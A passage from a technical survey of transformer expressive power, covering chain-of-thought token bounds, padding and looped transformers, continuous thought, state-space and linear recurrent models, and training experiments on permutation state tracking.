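Linearly many tokens are enough for the S5 word problem, which no log-precision transformer can solve in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1. They may not be enough for all context-free languages, the sets of strings that context-free grammars generate. The fastest known general algorithms for recognizing these languages take about as long as matrix multiplication, and every known method of matrix multiplication takes more than quadratic time. A transformer that recognized every context-free language with linearly many tokens would lead to a faster algorithm, because it could be simulated in about quadratic time. For connectivity in one-way networks, about n² tokens are enough,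 because a Turing machine can search the network in that many steps.

With polynomially many tokens, transformers can also solve P-complete problems, but they still cannot solve problems outside P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. A polynomial number of tokens can still be impractically large. For an input of length 1,000, n³ tokens would be a billion.

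### One token per gate

Li and colleagues simulate Boolean circuits instead of Turing machines. They number the gates so that each gate comes after its inputs, and the transformer writes the gates' values in that order, one per token. The vector for each position holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward step applies the gate.

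For example, a circuit with two input bits might have a gate 3 that computes NOT of bit 1 and a gate 4 that computes AND of bit 2 and gate 3. On the input 0, 1, the transformer writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer. Someone who didn't know the circuit would see only a string of bits, so the theorem doesn't require the chain of thought to be readable.

Simulating a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep the circuit is. The construction uses softmax attention, a constant number of bits per number, and vectors whose length is proportional to log n. But because the position vectors describe the circuit, each input length needs its own network. With polynomially many tokens, these networks can compute everything that non-uniform circuit families of polynomial size can, including all of P and some undecidable problems.

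Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers of polynomial width that generate T tokens can solve the same problems as circuits with about T + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. One pass can therefore do much more than combine two permutations. A table of about n⁷ entries is enough to combine log₂ n permutations of five objects at once, so about n / log₂ n tokens would suffice for the S5 word problem. Li and colleagues also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that for any fixed k, a transformer that generates nᵏ tokens can solve more problems with polynomial width than with logarithmic width.

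### Turing completeness with softmax attention

Merrill and Sabharwal's look-ups are hard to reproduce with softmax because neighboring positions have such similar scores. At position 1,000, the scores differ by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so softmax gives neighboring positions almost equal weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids these look-ups by simulating a different kind of machine.

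A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can. When a transformer simulates a counter machine, each token it generates represents one step of the machine. A counter's value is its starting value plus the net effect of all steps so far, which softmax attention can compute by averaging. For instance, to check whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine starts a counter at the number of a's and subtracts 2 at each step. It accepts if the counter reaches zero.

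Counting letters ignores their order, and Jiang and colleagues proved that counting alone cannot recognize palindromes. They restored the order by adding to each attention score a fixed bonus that depends only on the positions of the two tokens. The transformer then writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes where a letter occurs. In "abba", the letter a is at the first and last positions, which gives the pattern 1001. The construction reads the pattern from the digits after the first 0, so the transformer adds filler until the text has 41 tokens, which is 101001 in binary. An input of 100 letters would take more than 10³⁰ tokens.

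The simulation is also very slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that it needs a number of tokens exponential in t to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, with precision proportional to t. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the precision as logarithmic. The two descriptions agree if "logarithmic" refers to the length of the whole text, since that length is exponential in t and its logarithm is proportional to t. The result settles whether softmax transformers are universal in principle, but the method is too slow for real computations.

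### Low precision and summarized chains

Brösamle and Eckstein found a construction that works with softmax and rounded numbers with reasonable overhead. It starts from a hard-attention transformer in which nearly every intermediate number is −1, 0 or 1. Each position is written in binary across several entries of a vector, so any two positions differ by at least one bit. This makes the gaps between attention scores large enough for softmax to select the right position after moderate scaling. An extra feed-forward step after each attention step removes the remaining error by rounding any number within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that value.

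The construction still writes about one token per Turing machine step. From time to time it writes out the head's position in binary, so the network only has to add up the most recent moves. It finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, settling one bit of the position per layer. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Floating-point rounding can break earlier constructions on short texts, even with 32 bits.

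The result requires depth and width to grow with the logarithm of the maximum text length, so strictly speaking it is not a theorem about fixed-depth transformers. Growing depth adds power even without generated tokens. But the growth is slow, since doubling the maximum length adds only a constant number of layers.

A long chain of thought can also outgrow the context window. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore studied summarized chains, in which the model regularly writes a summary, discards everything before it, and continues. For a Turing machine, the summary lists the contents of the tape, the state and the head's position. If the machine runs for t steps on s cells, the transformer writes about t tokens in total but never needs more than about s of them at once. Each segment should be about as long as its summary, because with much shorter segments most tokens would go into repeated summaries,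 and much longer ones would fill the context window.

The savings can be very large, because a machine can run for exponentially many steps on a small tape. In a Sudoku test, a model that summarized after every 512 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which required between one and nine million tokens.

The constructions make different tradeoffs among attention, precision, size and speed. In the table, t is the number of Turing machine steps, s is the number of tape cells, and all entries omit constant factors.

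| Construction | Attention | Precision | Depth | Width | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Saturated | log t | Fixed | Fixed | t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Fixed | log t | t·log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | t | Fixed | Fixed | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log log t | log t | log t | t |
| The same, with summaries | Softmax | log log s | log s | log s | t, about s at a time |

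### How many tokens a task needs

Turing machines are a poor guide to how many tokens an ordinary algorithm needs, because the head must move along the tape to reach a stored value. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a random-access machine, which can read or change any memory cell in one step. After each instruction, the transformer writes the address and new value of every changed cell. An algorithm with t steps then takes about t·(log(n + t))² tokens, or t·log(n + t) if it doesn't multiply or divide. Simulating the same algorithm with a Turing machine could take t² tokens.

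Sorting 1,000 items, for example, takes about 10,000 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the direct simulation needs about 140,000 tokens for this, while going through a Turing machine needs up to 100 million. A direct simulation can't do much better, because writing a b-bit number takes tokens in proportion to b if the vocabulary is fixed. With ordinary tokens, the direct simulation also needs either vectors that grow with (log(n + t))² or an added recurrent layer.

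*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain problems cannot be solved with short chains of thought. The results are unconditional but apply only to transformers with unique hard attention.

| Problem | Tokens required, at least | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N·log N |
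| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Reachability with V points and E one-way links | E·log V | E·log V |

These figures also leave out constant factors. The bound for multiplication holds even for computing only the middle digit of the product. The method that comes close to that bound uses the Fourier transform and takes far fewer steps than the schoolbook method, which takes about N².

The proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes some input bits so that every vector computed from the input depends on at most c of the remaining bits. With H heads per layer and L layers, fixing at most c·H·L more bits then determines the first generated token. Fixing up to c·H·L more determines the second, and so on. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token, including the answer, while most input bits are still free. But the parity of a string stays undetermined until every bit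 is fixed, so no such chain can compute it.

A hard-attention transformer can recognize a finite automaton's language with no generated tokens if that language is in AC0. Otherwise, the number of generated tokens must grow in proportion to the input length.

The bounds describe how the number of tokens grows with input length, but they give no useful minimum for real inputs. If c is close to the 440 million that Hahn's method gives for a small two-layer example, the guaranteed minimum is less than one token for any input of realistic length. The bounds also don't carry over to softmax attention, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity without generating any tokens. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic type of transformer could solve any of the problems they study with a much shorter chain that training can find.

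### Whether training finds such weights

One objection to all these constructions is that they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own simulation of Turing machines.

Chains may make learning easier. Parity is hard to learn in one pass, but if the transformer writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit. Amiri and colleagues cite work by Hahn and Rofin showing that good weight settings are then much less isolated.

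Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, can train a one-layer softmax transformer without position vectors to solve state-tracking problems step by step. The training examples write out the intermediate states. The result holds even for non-solvable groups such as S5. According to Huang and colleagues, this is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a constant-depth transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem.

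How far the learned method extends to longer problems depends on what the chain records. If it records the whole arrangement of five objects, exactly one of the 120 permutations leads from any given arrangement to any other. A network trained on short problems then also solves much longer ones, up to length dᵉ, where d is the longest length the setup allows and e is some constant between 0 and 1. If the chain records only the place of a single object, several permutations fit each move. For example, 24 of them move the object from place 1 to place 3. These extra possibilities spread out the attention, and the network solves only problems that are longer than its training problems by at most a constant factor.

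Huang and colleagues proved that even in the harder case, if the network trains on its own solutions at one length, it learns to solve problems twice as long. Repeating this about log₂ d times reaches length d, so ten doublings take the network from single-step problems to problems of about 1,000 steps.

Jiang and colleagues prove a more general guarantee, but only for an idealized learner that favors simple transformers among those that fit all inputs up to some length. Once that length is large enough, the learner chooses a transformer that is correct for inputs of every length. The theorem doesn't give the required length or show that gradient descent behaves like this learner.

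Both guarantees assume that the training problems come with correct chains. Neither proof covers models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which are rewarded for their answers and have to discover useful intermediate steps themselves.

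## Proofs about recurrence, repeated layers and blank tokens

Besides having a transformer write text, developers can give it more computation by adding blank tokens to the input, running the same layers several times, feeding a vector back in place of a token, or using recurrent layers, which carry a state from one token to the next. None of these four methods leaves intermediate results that people can read. They differ in how many successive steps they add. The table gives the counts for a model with L layers and an input of n tokens.

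| Method | Successive steps before the answer |
|---|---|
| Blank tokens, however many | L layers |
| The whole stack repeated R times | L·R layers |
| T vectors fed back as input | L·(T + 1) layers |
| Nonlinear recurrent layers | About n + L state updates |
| Linear recurrent layers | About L·log₂ n rounds, because a computer can combine the updates in pairs |

### Blank tokens as gates

A model doesn't have to generate blank tokens, so a graphics processor can process them and the input all at once. Each blank token gets its own vector in every layer, which lets the network do more computation in parallel.

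London and Kanade used blank tokens to evaluate circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier transformer could evaluate any threshold circuit described in its input. London and Kanade instead put the description in the position vectors and assigned one blank token to each gate and one to each wire. For each level of the circuit, one transformer layer copies values to the wires, and the next computes each gate from its wires.

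The parity circuit for n bits, for example, has n + 1 gates. The first n gates each read all n bits, and the final gate reads those n gates, which makes n² + n wires. The gates and wires together require (n + 1)² blank tokens, which is 25 for four bits and about a million for a thousand bits. Four layers are enough in both cases.

Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens and vectors of length proportional to log n can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it is logarithmic. Blank tokens can't take them beyond TC0 because an input of n tokens with n³ blank tokens still has polynomial length, so the proof that fixed-depth transformers stay in TC0 still applies.

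London and Kanade proved that constant-precision transformers need the blank tokens to solve every problem in AC0. Without them, circuits of size nᵏ can simulate all these transformers, where n is the number of input tokens and k is the same for every transformer, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. The proof allows a separate, unrelated network for each input length. If a simple program has to generate the networks, London and Kanade showed a gain only for a fixed number of layers and with 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ blank tokens. For c = 2 and 1,024 input tokens, that is 2¹⁰⁰ blank tokens.

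Blank tokens also cannot replace layers. London and Kanade proved that, for any number of layers, constant-precision transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve more problems with some larger fixed number of layers. This follows from Håstad's work on shallow circuits and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

### Blank tokens as combinations of positions

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. For each problem, a single set of weights works for every input length, without position vectors. The proof assumes saturated attention and uses the equivalence between TC0 and first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Every log-precision transformer has an equivalent sentence in this logic, and blank tokens make it possible to build an equivalent transformer for every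 sentence.

One part of the earlier example sentence requires that no b comes before an a:

¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

For a string of eight letters, the transformer uses 64 blank tokens, one for each pair of values of k and ℓ. The token for k = 5 and ℓ = 3 looks up the fifth and third letters. Because 3 is less than 5, it stores 1 if the fifth letter is an a and the third is a b. Each token then averages the stored values of the eight tokens that share its k. If the average is above 1/16, at least one of the eight holds a 1, so some ℓ works for this k. The network then checks in the same way whether any k works, and reverses the answer.

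A sentence with v variables needs nᵛ blank tokens and about one layer for each level of nesting. Both v and the nesting are fixed for a given sentence, so the number of layers is fixed too. Jacob Pfau and colleagues had left open whether padded transformers could solve every problem in TC0. This was difficult to prove because sentences could refer to the binary digits of a position's number, which are hard to compute with attention. Merrill and Sabharwal avoided these digits by using a quantifier that takes a majority over pairs of positions.

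Blank tokens can also make up for the one-way attention of decoders. A decoder with L layers and L·n blank tokens can reproduce an encoder with L layers if each block of n blank tokens computes one encoder layer by attending to the block before it.

### Permutations combined in a tree

Blank tokens add no depth, so a fixed-depth transformer that uses them still cannot solve the S5 word problem unless TC0 equals NC1. A transformer can solve it if a few layers are added each time the input doubles in length. The network combines neighboring permutations in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 permutations take ten rounds.

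The shortcuts of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* use different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that repeats the same eight layers at every level and works for all lengths. Because the weights are the same at every level, each position has to work out for itself whether it still takes part. This requires dividing small integers, so Merrill and Sabharwal designed seven layers that compute a quotient and a remainder. The whole transformer has

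8·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers

or 4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 if the weights may differ from level to level. For 1,024 permutations, this comes to 89 or 45 layers. The construction works for any regular language.

The formula also shows how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. With different weights at each level, 32 layers are enough for 64 permutations and 80 layers for about 262,000. So an 80-layer transformer exists that solves the S5 word problem for inputs as long as a book, even if none can solve it at every length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with even permutations, trained networks needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length, close to the 4 in the construction.

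### Paths found by doubling

Merrill and Sabharwal solved graph connectivity with a similar idea. In a network with links 1→2→3→4→5, the transformer starts with paths of one link. In the first round it joins pairs of these into longer paths, such as 1 to 3 and 3 to 5. In the second round it joins those two into a path from 1 to 5. Each round doubles the maximum path length, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds are enough for n points.

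The input lists whether a link joins each pair of the n points. After that come n³ blank tokens, one for each triple. In each round, the blank token for the triple 1, 3, 5, for example, checks whether the transformer has found paths from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. The token for the pair 1, 5 then checks whether both paths were found for any midpoint. Each round takes two layers, and the transformer has 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in total.

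By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. But 128 points also require about two million blank tokens, and 2.1 billion points would require 10²⁸. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limit of 2.1 billion points practically unbounded, which is true of the depth but not of the number of blank tokens.

The method works for one-way links, so it solves an NL-complete problem. NC1 circuits also have logarithmic depth, but they cannot solve this problem unless NC1 equals NL. Transformers have the advantage because an attention head can combine values from any number of positions in one step, while each gate of an NC1 circuit has only two inputs.

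### Repeated layers with blank tokens

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the input length n without new weights. Looped transformers that also get polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in some larger circuit classes. The class TCᵏ consists of the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ, and NC is the union of these classes for all k.

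| Number of loops, up to a constant factor | For 1,024 tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | TC0 |
| log n | 10 | TC1, which includes all of NL |
| (log n)² | 100 | TC2 |
| (log n)ᵏ | 10ᵏ | TCᵏ |
| Any fixed power of log n | – | NC |

These transformers can do no more than TCᵏ because each loop is a constant-depth threshold circuit, and stacking (log n)ᵏ of them gives a circuit of the corresponding depth. To show that they can do everything in TCᵏ, Merrill and Sabharwal used reductions in several stages:

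1. With blank tokens, a fixed number of layers can compute everything in TC0, including the simple translations that reductions use.
2. With log n loops, the transformer can solve connectivity. Every problem in NL translates into connectivity, so it can solve all of NL.
3. NL includes everything that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute, so the transformer can now carry out more complicated translations as well.
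4. With (log n)ᵏ loops, it can evaluate any described threshold circuit of that depth. Every problem in TCᵏ translates into evaluating such a circuit.

Svete and colleagues found that these results, like those for a fixed number of layers, hold for softmax and saturated attention and for any polynomial width. With constant precision, the classes are ACᵏ, whose circuits have no majority gates, but their union is also NC.

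NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. It includes evaluating Boolean formulas and recognizing any fixed context-free language. When the grammar is part of the input, recognition becomes P-complete, and none of the loop counts in the table is enough unless NC equals P. Polynomially many loops would be enough, because a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought with one loop per token.

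### Loops compared with written tokens

A loop can do more than a written token because it updates the vectors at all positions, while a token passes on only a few bits. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that a looped transformer can simulate a circuit with a number of loops proportional to the circuit's depth. Their construction for written tokens uses a number of tokens proportional to the circuit's size. A circuit that combines 1,024 bits in pairs has 1,023 gates in 10 levels, so their constructions take about 10 loops or about 1,000 tokens.

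With (log n)ᵏ loops, polynomial width and logarithmic precision, looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in non-uniform TCᵏ, where "non-uniform" means that Xu and Sato allow a different network for each input length. With (log n)ᵏ written tokens instead of loops, the same kind of transformer can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof divides the chain of thought into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log n tokens. A constant-depth circuit can compute each block, because log n tokens don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. Loops are therefore more powerful than the same number of tokens if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹.

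The comparison is based on the number of steps, not total work. The looped network may need weights in proportion to the circuit's size, and each loop recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that running a loop still takes about as long as generating a token, because token generation leaves most of the processor idle while it waits for memory.

They also found that written tokens have an advantage, which comes from randomness rather than from the text itself. A model that picks its tokens at random can estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which exact counting is intractable. Under standard assumptions, their looped models cannot do this because they are deterministic.

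A model can also combine loops with written tokens. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, proved that running the block R times per token can reduce both the length of a chain of thought and the required context window by a factor of R. Their transformer simulates a machine that keeps its memory in queues. At each step, the machine removes one item from the front of every queue and adds one at the back. The item at the front entered the queue a fixed number of steps earlier, so an attention head can find it by looking a fixed distance back.

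The third loop at one token can read only what the third loop at earlier tokens stored. Zhou and Lu therefore chose the queue lengths so that each item is stored at the loop that will read it.

To simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells, the transformer needs, up to constant factors,

t·s^(1/k) / R tokens and a context window of s / R

where k is a fixed number that determines how many attention heads it has. With a million cells, k = 2 and R = 100, this is about 10 tokens per machine step instead of 1,000, and a window of 10,000 tokens instead of a million. But the theorem requires R to be at most about s^(1/k), so the number of tokens never falls below about one per step of the Turing machine. The savings are relative to a simulation that uses many tokens for each step.

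The theorem also assumes that the model's memory already contains the machine's starting data in the right arrangement. Zhou and Lu didn't count the work needed to arrange the data or prove that reading a prompt in the usual way would do it. They conjecture that the visible length of a chain of thought need not measure how much serial computation a model does. A model that computes in hidden steps might be hard to train, since next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on those steps.

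Masked diffusion models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds, gain less. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *LED* that these models stay in TC0 with about log n steps and fixed-size blocks, because they never change a token after filling it in. Diffusion models that rewrite their tokens can solve every problem in NC1, but the proof allows them polynomially many steps.

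### Vectors fed back as input

In a continuous chain of thought, the model uses its final vector directly as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Each vector adds as many successive layers as a written token would, but it can carry far more information into the next pass.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) used this to search a network with one-way links. The task is to decide which of two points can be reached from a starting point. Suppose the start is A and the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. The first vector fed back is the sum of the vectors for A, B and C, rescaled to length one. The second is the rescaled sum for A, B, C, D and E. After c steps, the vector represents every point within c links of the start.

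Two layers can compute each step. The first copies the two ends of each link into a single position. In the second, the current vector attends to all links that start at a point it contains, and adds the points those links lead to. A feed-forward step then removes entries that are too small and gives the remaining points equal weight. At the end, the model checks which of the two candidates the vector contains.

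The number of steps is at most about the diameter of the network, the largest number of links needed to get from one point to another. The best known method with written tokens takes about n² steps for n points, because it has to explore one path at a time. Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that every method with written tokens needs that many steps, so the gap could be smaller.

The construction also requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, because each token has its own direction at a right angle to all the others. The search extends by only one link at a time, so a chain of 1,024 points takes about 1,000 vectors. The doubling method takes ten rounds on the same chain but needs about a billion blank tokens.

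Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on problems that required three or four links. It solved nearly all of them with continuous vectors and about 75 percent with written steps. A 12-layer network with written steps solved 83 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The training data showed only one correct path for each problem, but the vectors came to represent several possible paths at once.

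For longer computations, Xu and Sato proved that (log n)ᵏ vectors give the same power as (log n)ᵏ loops, if the width can grow polynomially.

### Why linear recurrence can stay in TC0

State-space models are a type of recurrent network that developers proposed as an alternative to transformers. At each token, a layer updates its state h with a linear formula:

hᵢ = Aᵢ·hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ·xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector for the current token, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. This looks like a chain of n successive steps, but in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC0 at logarithmic precision. Because the formula is linear, it can be written out in full. After three tokens, starting from a state of zero, it gives

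h₃ = A₃·A₂·B₁·x₁ + A₃·B₂·x₂ + B₃·x₃

A circuit can compute all the terms in parallel and add them up. The only difficulty is computing the long products of A matrices. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every token, so these products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own number, and the products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product, so each layer adds only constant depth.

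A fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers therefore cannot solve the S5 word problem unless TC0 equals NC1. Both designs update their state once per token, but these updates provide no more serial computation than attention does.

### Recurrent layers that can track five objects

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal described two changes that let a single layer solve the S5 word problem. One is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every update. The layer can then simulate any finite automaton, by using the current state and token to look up the next state. Applying a nonlinear function only to the layer's output, as Mamba does, isn't enough.

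The other change is to let A be any matrix that depends on the token. The state can then be a list of five numbers that stand for the objects A to E, and each instruction can be a matrix that rearranges the list. The three instructions from the earlier example give

(1, 2, 3, 4, 5) → (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) → (2, 3, 1, 4, 5) → (5, 2, 3, 1, 4)

which is the arrangement EBCAD. The update is still linear, so a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs and finish in about log₂ n rounds.

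Computing a full matrix for every token takes a lot of compute. DeltaNet, a more recent design, uses matrices of the form I − β·k·kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector and β is a number. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first two entries, so 1 and 2 become 2 and 1. With β = 1, both become 1.5, and their order is lost.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) shows that a linear recurrent network cannot compute parity if its matrices have only positive eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions. Parity needs a state that flips at every 1, for example by changing sign. If β stays between 0 and 1, DeltaNet's eigenvalues are never negative. Allowing β up to 2 makes negative eigenvalues possible, so DeltaNet can compute parity.

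One such matrix can swap only two objects, and rearranging five objects can take four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) multiplies several of these matrices together for each token. With m matrices per token, one layer can track any permutations of up to m + 1 objects, so four matrices are enough for S5. With several layers and enough matrices per token, the network can recognize any regular language.

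### Power and parallel speed

Recurrent layers that can solve more problems are harder to run in parallel. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, measured this difficulty by the depth of a circuit whose gates have two inputs. They proved that every linear recurrent network of fixed depth can solve only problems in PNC1, a class between NC1 and L. A problem is in PNC1 if it can be solved by checking whether the result of an arithmetic circuit of logarithmic depth is positive.

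| Type of layer | Class | Circuit depth, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, S4, Mamba | TC0 | log n |
| Linear, with matrices that move and rescale entries | NC1 | log n |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | log n · log* n |
| Nonlinear, logarithmic precision | L | Probably (log n)² |
| Nonlinear, polynomial precision | P | Probably more than any fixed power of log n |

In every row except the first, the networks can solve a problem complete for the class. For DeltaNet and RWKV-7, another recent linear design, the problem is to multiply a sequence of three-by-three matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and check whether one entry of the product is positive, and four layers are enough to solve it. The extra factor log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n to reach 1. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues put it at about 3 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens.

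For nonlinear networks with logarithmic precision, the complete problem is a version of connectivity in which each point has at most one outgoing link and the links are listed in order. Suppose the start is point 1 and the links are 1→4, 2→3, 4→7 and 7→9. The network reads the list once and stores only its current point. It moves from 1 to 4, ignores the link from 2, then moves to 7 and 9. A linear network cannot solve this problem unless every problem in L has much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

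Polynomial precision lets a nonlinear network store a stack of symbols in the digits of one number. Two such stacks can simulate the tape of a Turing machine, which lets the network solve P-complete problems. The number formats used in practice are far too short for this, so the row for logarithmic precision is more realistic. At lengths of 64,000 to a million tokens, log₂ n is between 16 and 20, and (log₂ n)² is between 256 and 400. Running a nonlinear recurrent network in parallel would therefore take roughly 16 to 20 times as many successive steps as running a transformer.

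## Training experiments that test the predicted limits

The theorems on depth, recurrence and blank tokens show what a network can compute with some setting of its weights. To see what networks learn in training, researchers train small ones on tasks taken from the proofs. They can generate as much data as they want for these tasks and check every answer.

A single result of this kind is weak evidence about a limit. Success at one length doesn't contradict a theorem about all lengths, and a failure may be due to the training rather than the architecture. Experiments are more informative when they vary depth and length together to see whether the required depth grows as predicted, or when they compare tasks that differ only in a property that matters in theory, such as whether the underlying group is solvable.

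### Automata in 16 layers or fewer

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports an early set of experiments alongside its proofs that shallow solutions exist. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including parity, walks in a corridor, and S5. Each input had 100 symbols, and the network had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. It saw at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so it could not memorize the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. The transformers needed more layers for automata in which the order of the steps matters.

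The result for S5 is compatible with the limit on fixed depth, because combining 100 permutations in pairs takes seven rounds and 16 layers allow two layers per round. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell again as training continued. The experiment shows that training can find these solutions, but not that it usually does.

The learned solutions also generalized poorly. On parity, accuracy dropped for strings whose number of ones was rare in the training data, as one would expect from a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older type of nonlinear recurrent network, stayed at 100 percent on the longer sequences. A transformer that learned to write out the states one at a time, with attention that favored recent tokens, also stayed at 100 percent.

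### Required depth as sequences get longer

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested the role of solvability in 2024 with three tasks that each have 60 possible states:

- **Addition modulo 60**, where order doesn't matter.
- **Even permutations of four objects, combined with addition modulo 5**, where order matters but the group is solvable.
- **Even permutations of five objects**, which are non-solvable.

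The experiments measured the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy at each sequence length. A one-layer recurrent network handled all three tasks at every length tested, as did a single linear recurrent layer whose matrix could depend freely on the token. On permutations of five objects, transformers and the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, as the theory predicts if TC0 and NC1 differ. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences on the solvable group of permutations, which constant-depth threshold circuits can handle.

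Merrill and Sabharwal then measured how fast the required depth grows for five objects. They kept the task and the 95 percent threshold of their width experiments, with sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, but held the width at 512 and varied the depth d from 6 to 24 layers. The greatest length n that the best networks handled closely followed

d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8

The table compares this line with their construction that combines permutations in a tree, in the version whose weights differ from level to level.

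| Layers | Permutations, from the fitted line | Permutations, from the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

The trained networks handled much longer sequences than the construction guarantees at the same depth. This is consistent with the construction, which shows only that some number of layers is enough. The required depth grows with sequence length at nearly the same rate in the trained networks as in the construction. The conditional limit rules out only a fixed depth for all lengths, so the logarithmic curve supports the construction more directly than it supports the limit.

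*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) repeated the test with 1 to 8 layers and sequences of up to 128 even permutations. Transformers again improved roughly as a logarithmic rule predicts. State-space models improved only up to four or five layers. For example, a version of Mamba that allows negative entries in its matrices handled 35 permutations with five layers and 36 with eight. Some deeper models did worse than shallower ones, which must be a failure of training, because the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged.

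### Why solvable groups also needed more layers

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal gave two possible explanations for why the required depth grew on the solvable group. Either the networks could not express a constant-depth solution, even though threshold circuits can, or they could express one but training did not find it. Later experiments at least partly support the second explanation.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that a state-space model with k layers of complex-valued diagonal matrices can track any solvable group that shrinks to the identity within k rounds of taking commutators. The permutations of three objects take two rounds, so two layers are enough. In the experiments of *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, however, a two-layer model with complex entries failed to learn any of the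 groups of this kind. The version of Mamba with negative entries, which has a more restricted range of matrices, learned two of them and partly learned the permutations of three objects.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some of the models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started with random weights. The researchers then examined the networks' internal computation by running each one on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors at the first t positions in one run with those from the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

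The stretch of early positions whose vectors were irrelevant to the answer grew exponentially with depth. In a network that updated the arrangement one permutation at a time, it would grow by only one position per layer. The exponential growth fits a network that combines permutations in pairs, then in fours, and so on. Small classifiers trained to read the current arrangement from the vectors also supported this, since the length of sequence they could handle grew exponentially with depth. In a network that combines permutations this way, most intermediate vectors describe the combined effect of a stretch of permutations, and the current arrangement appears only near the end of the computation.

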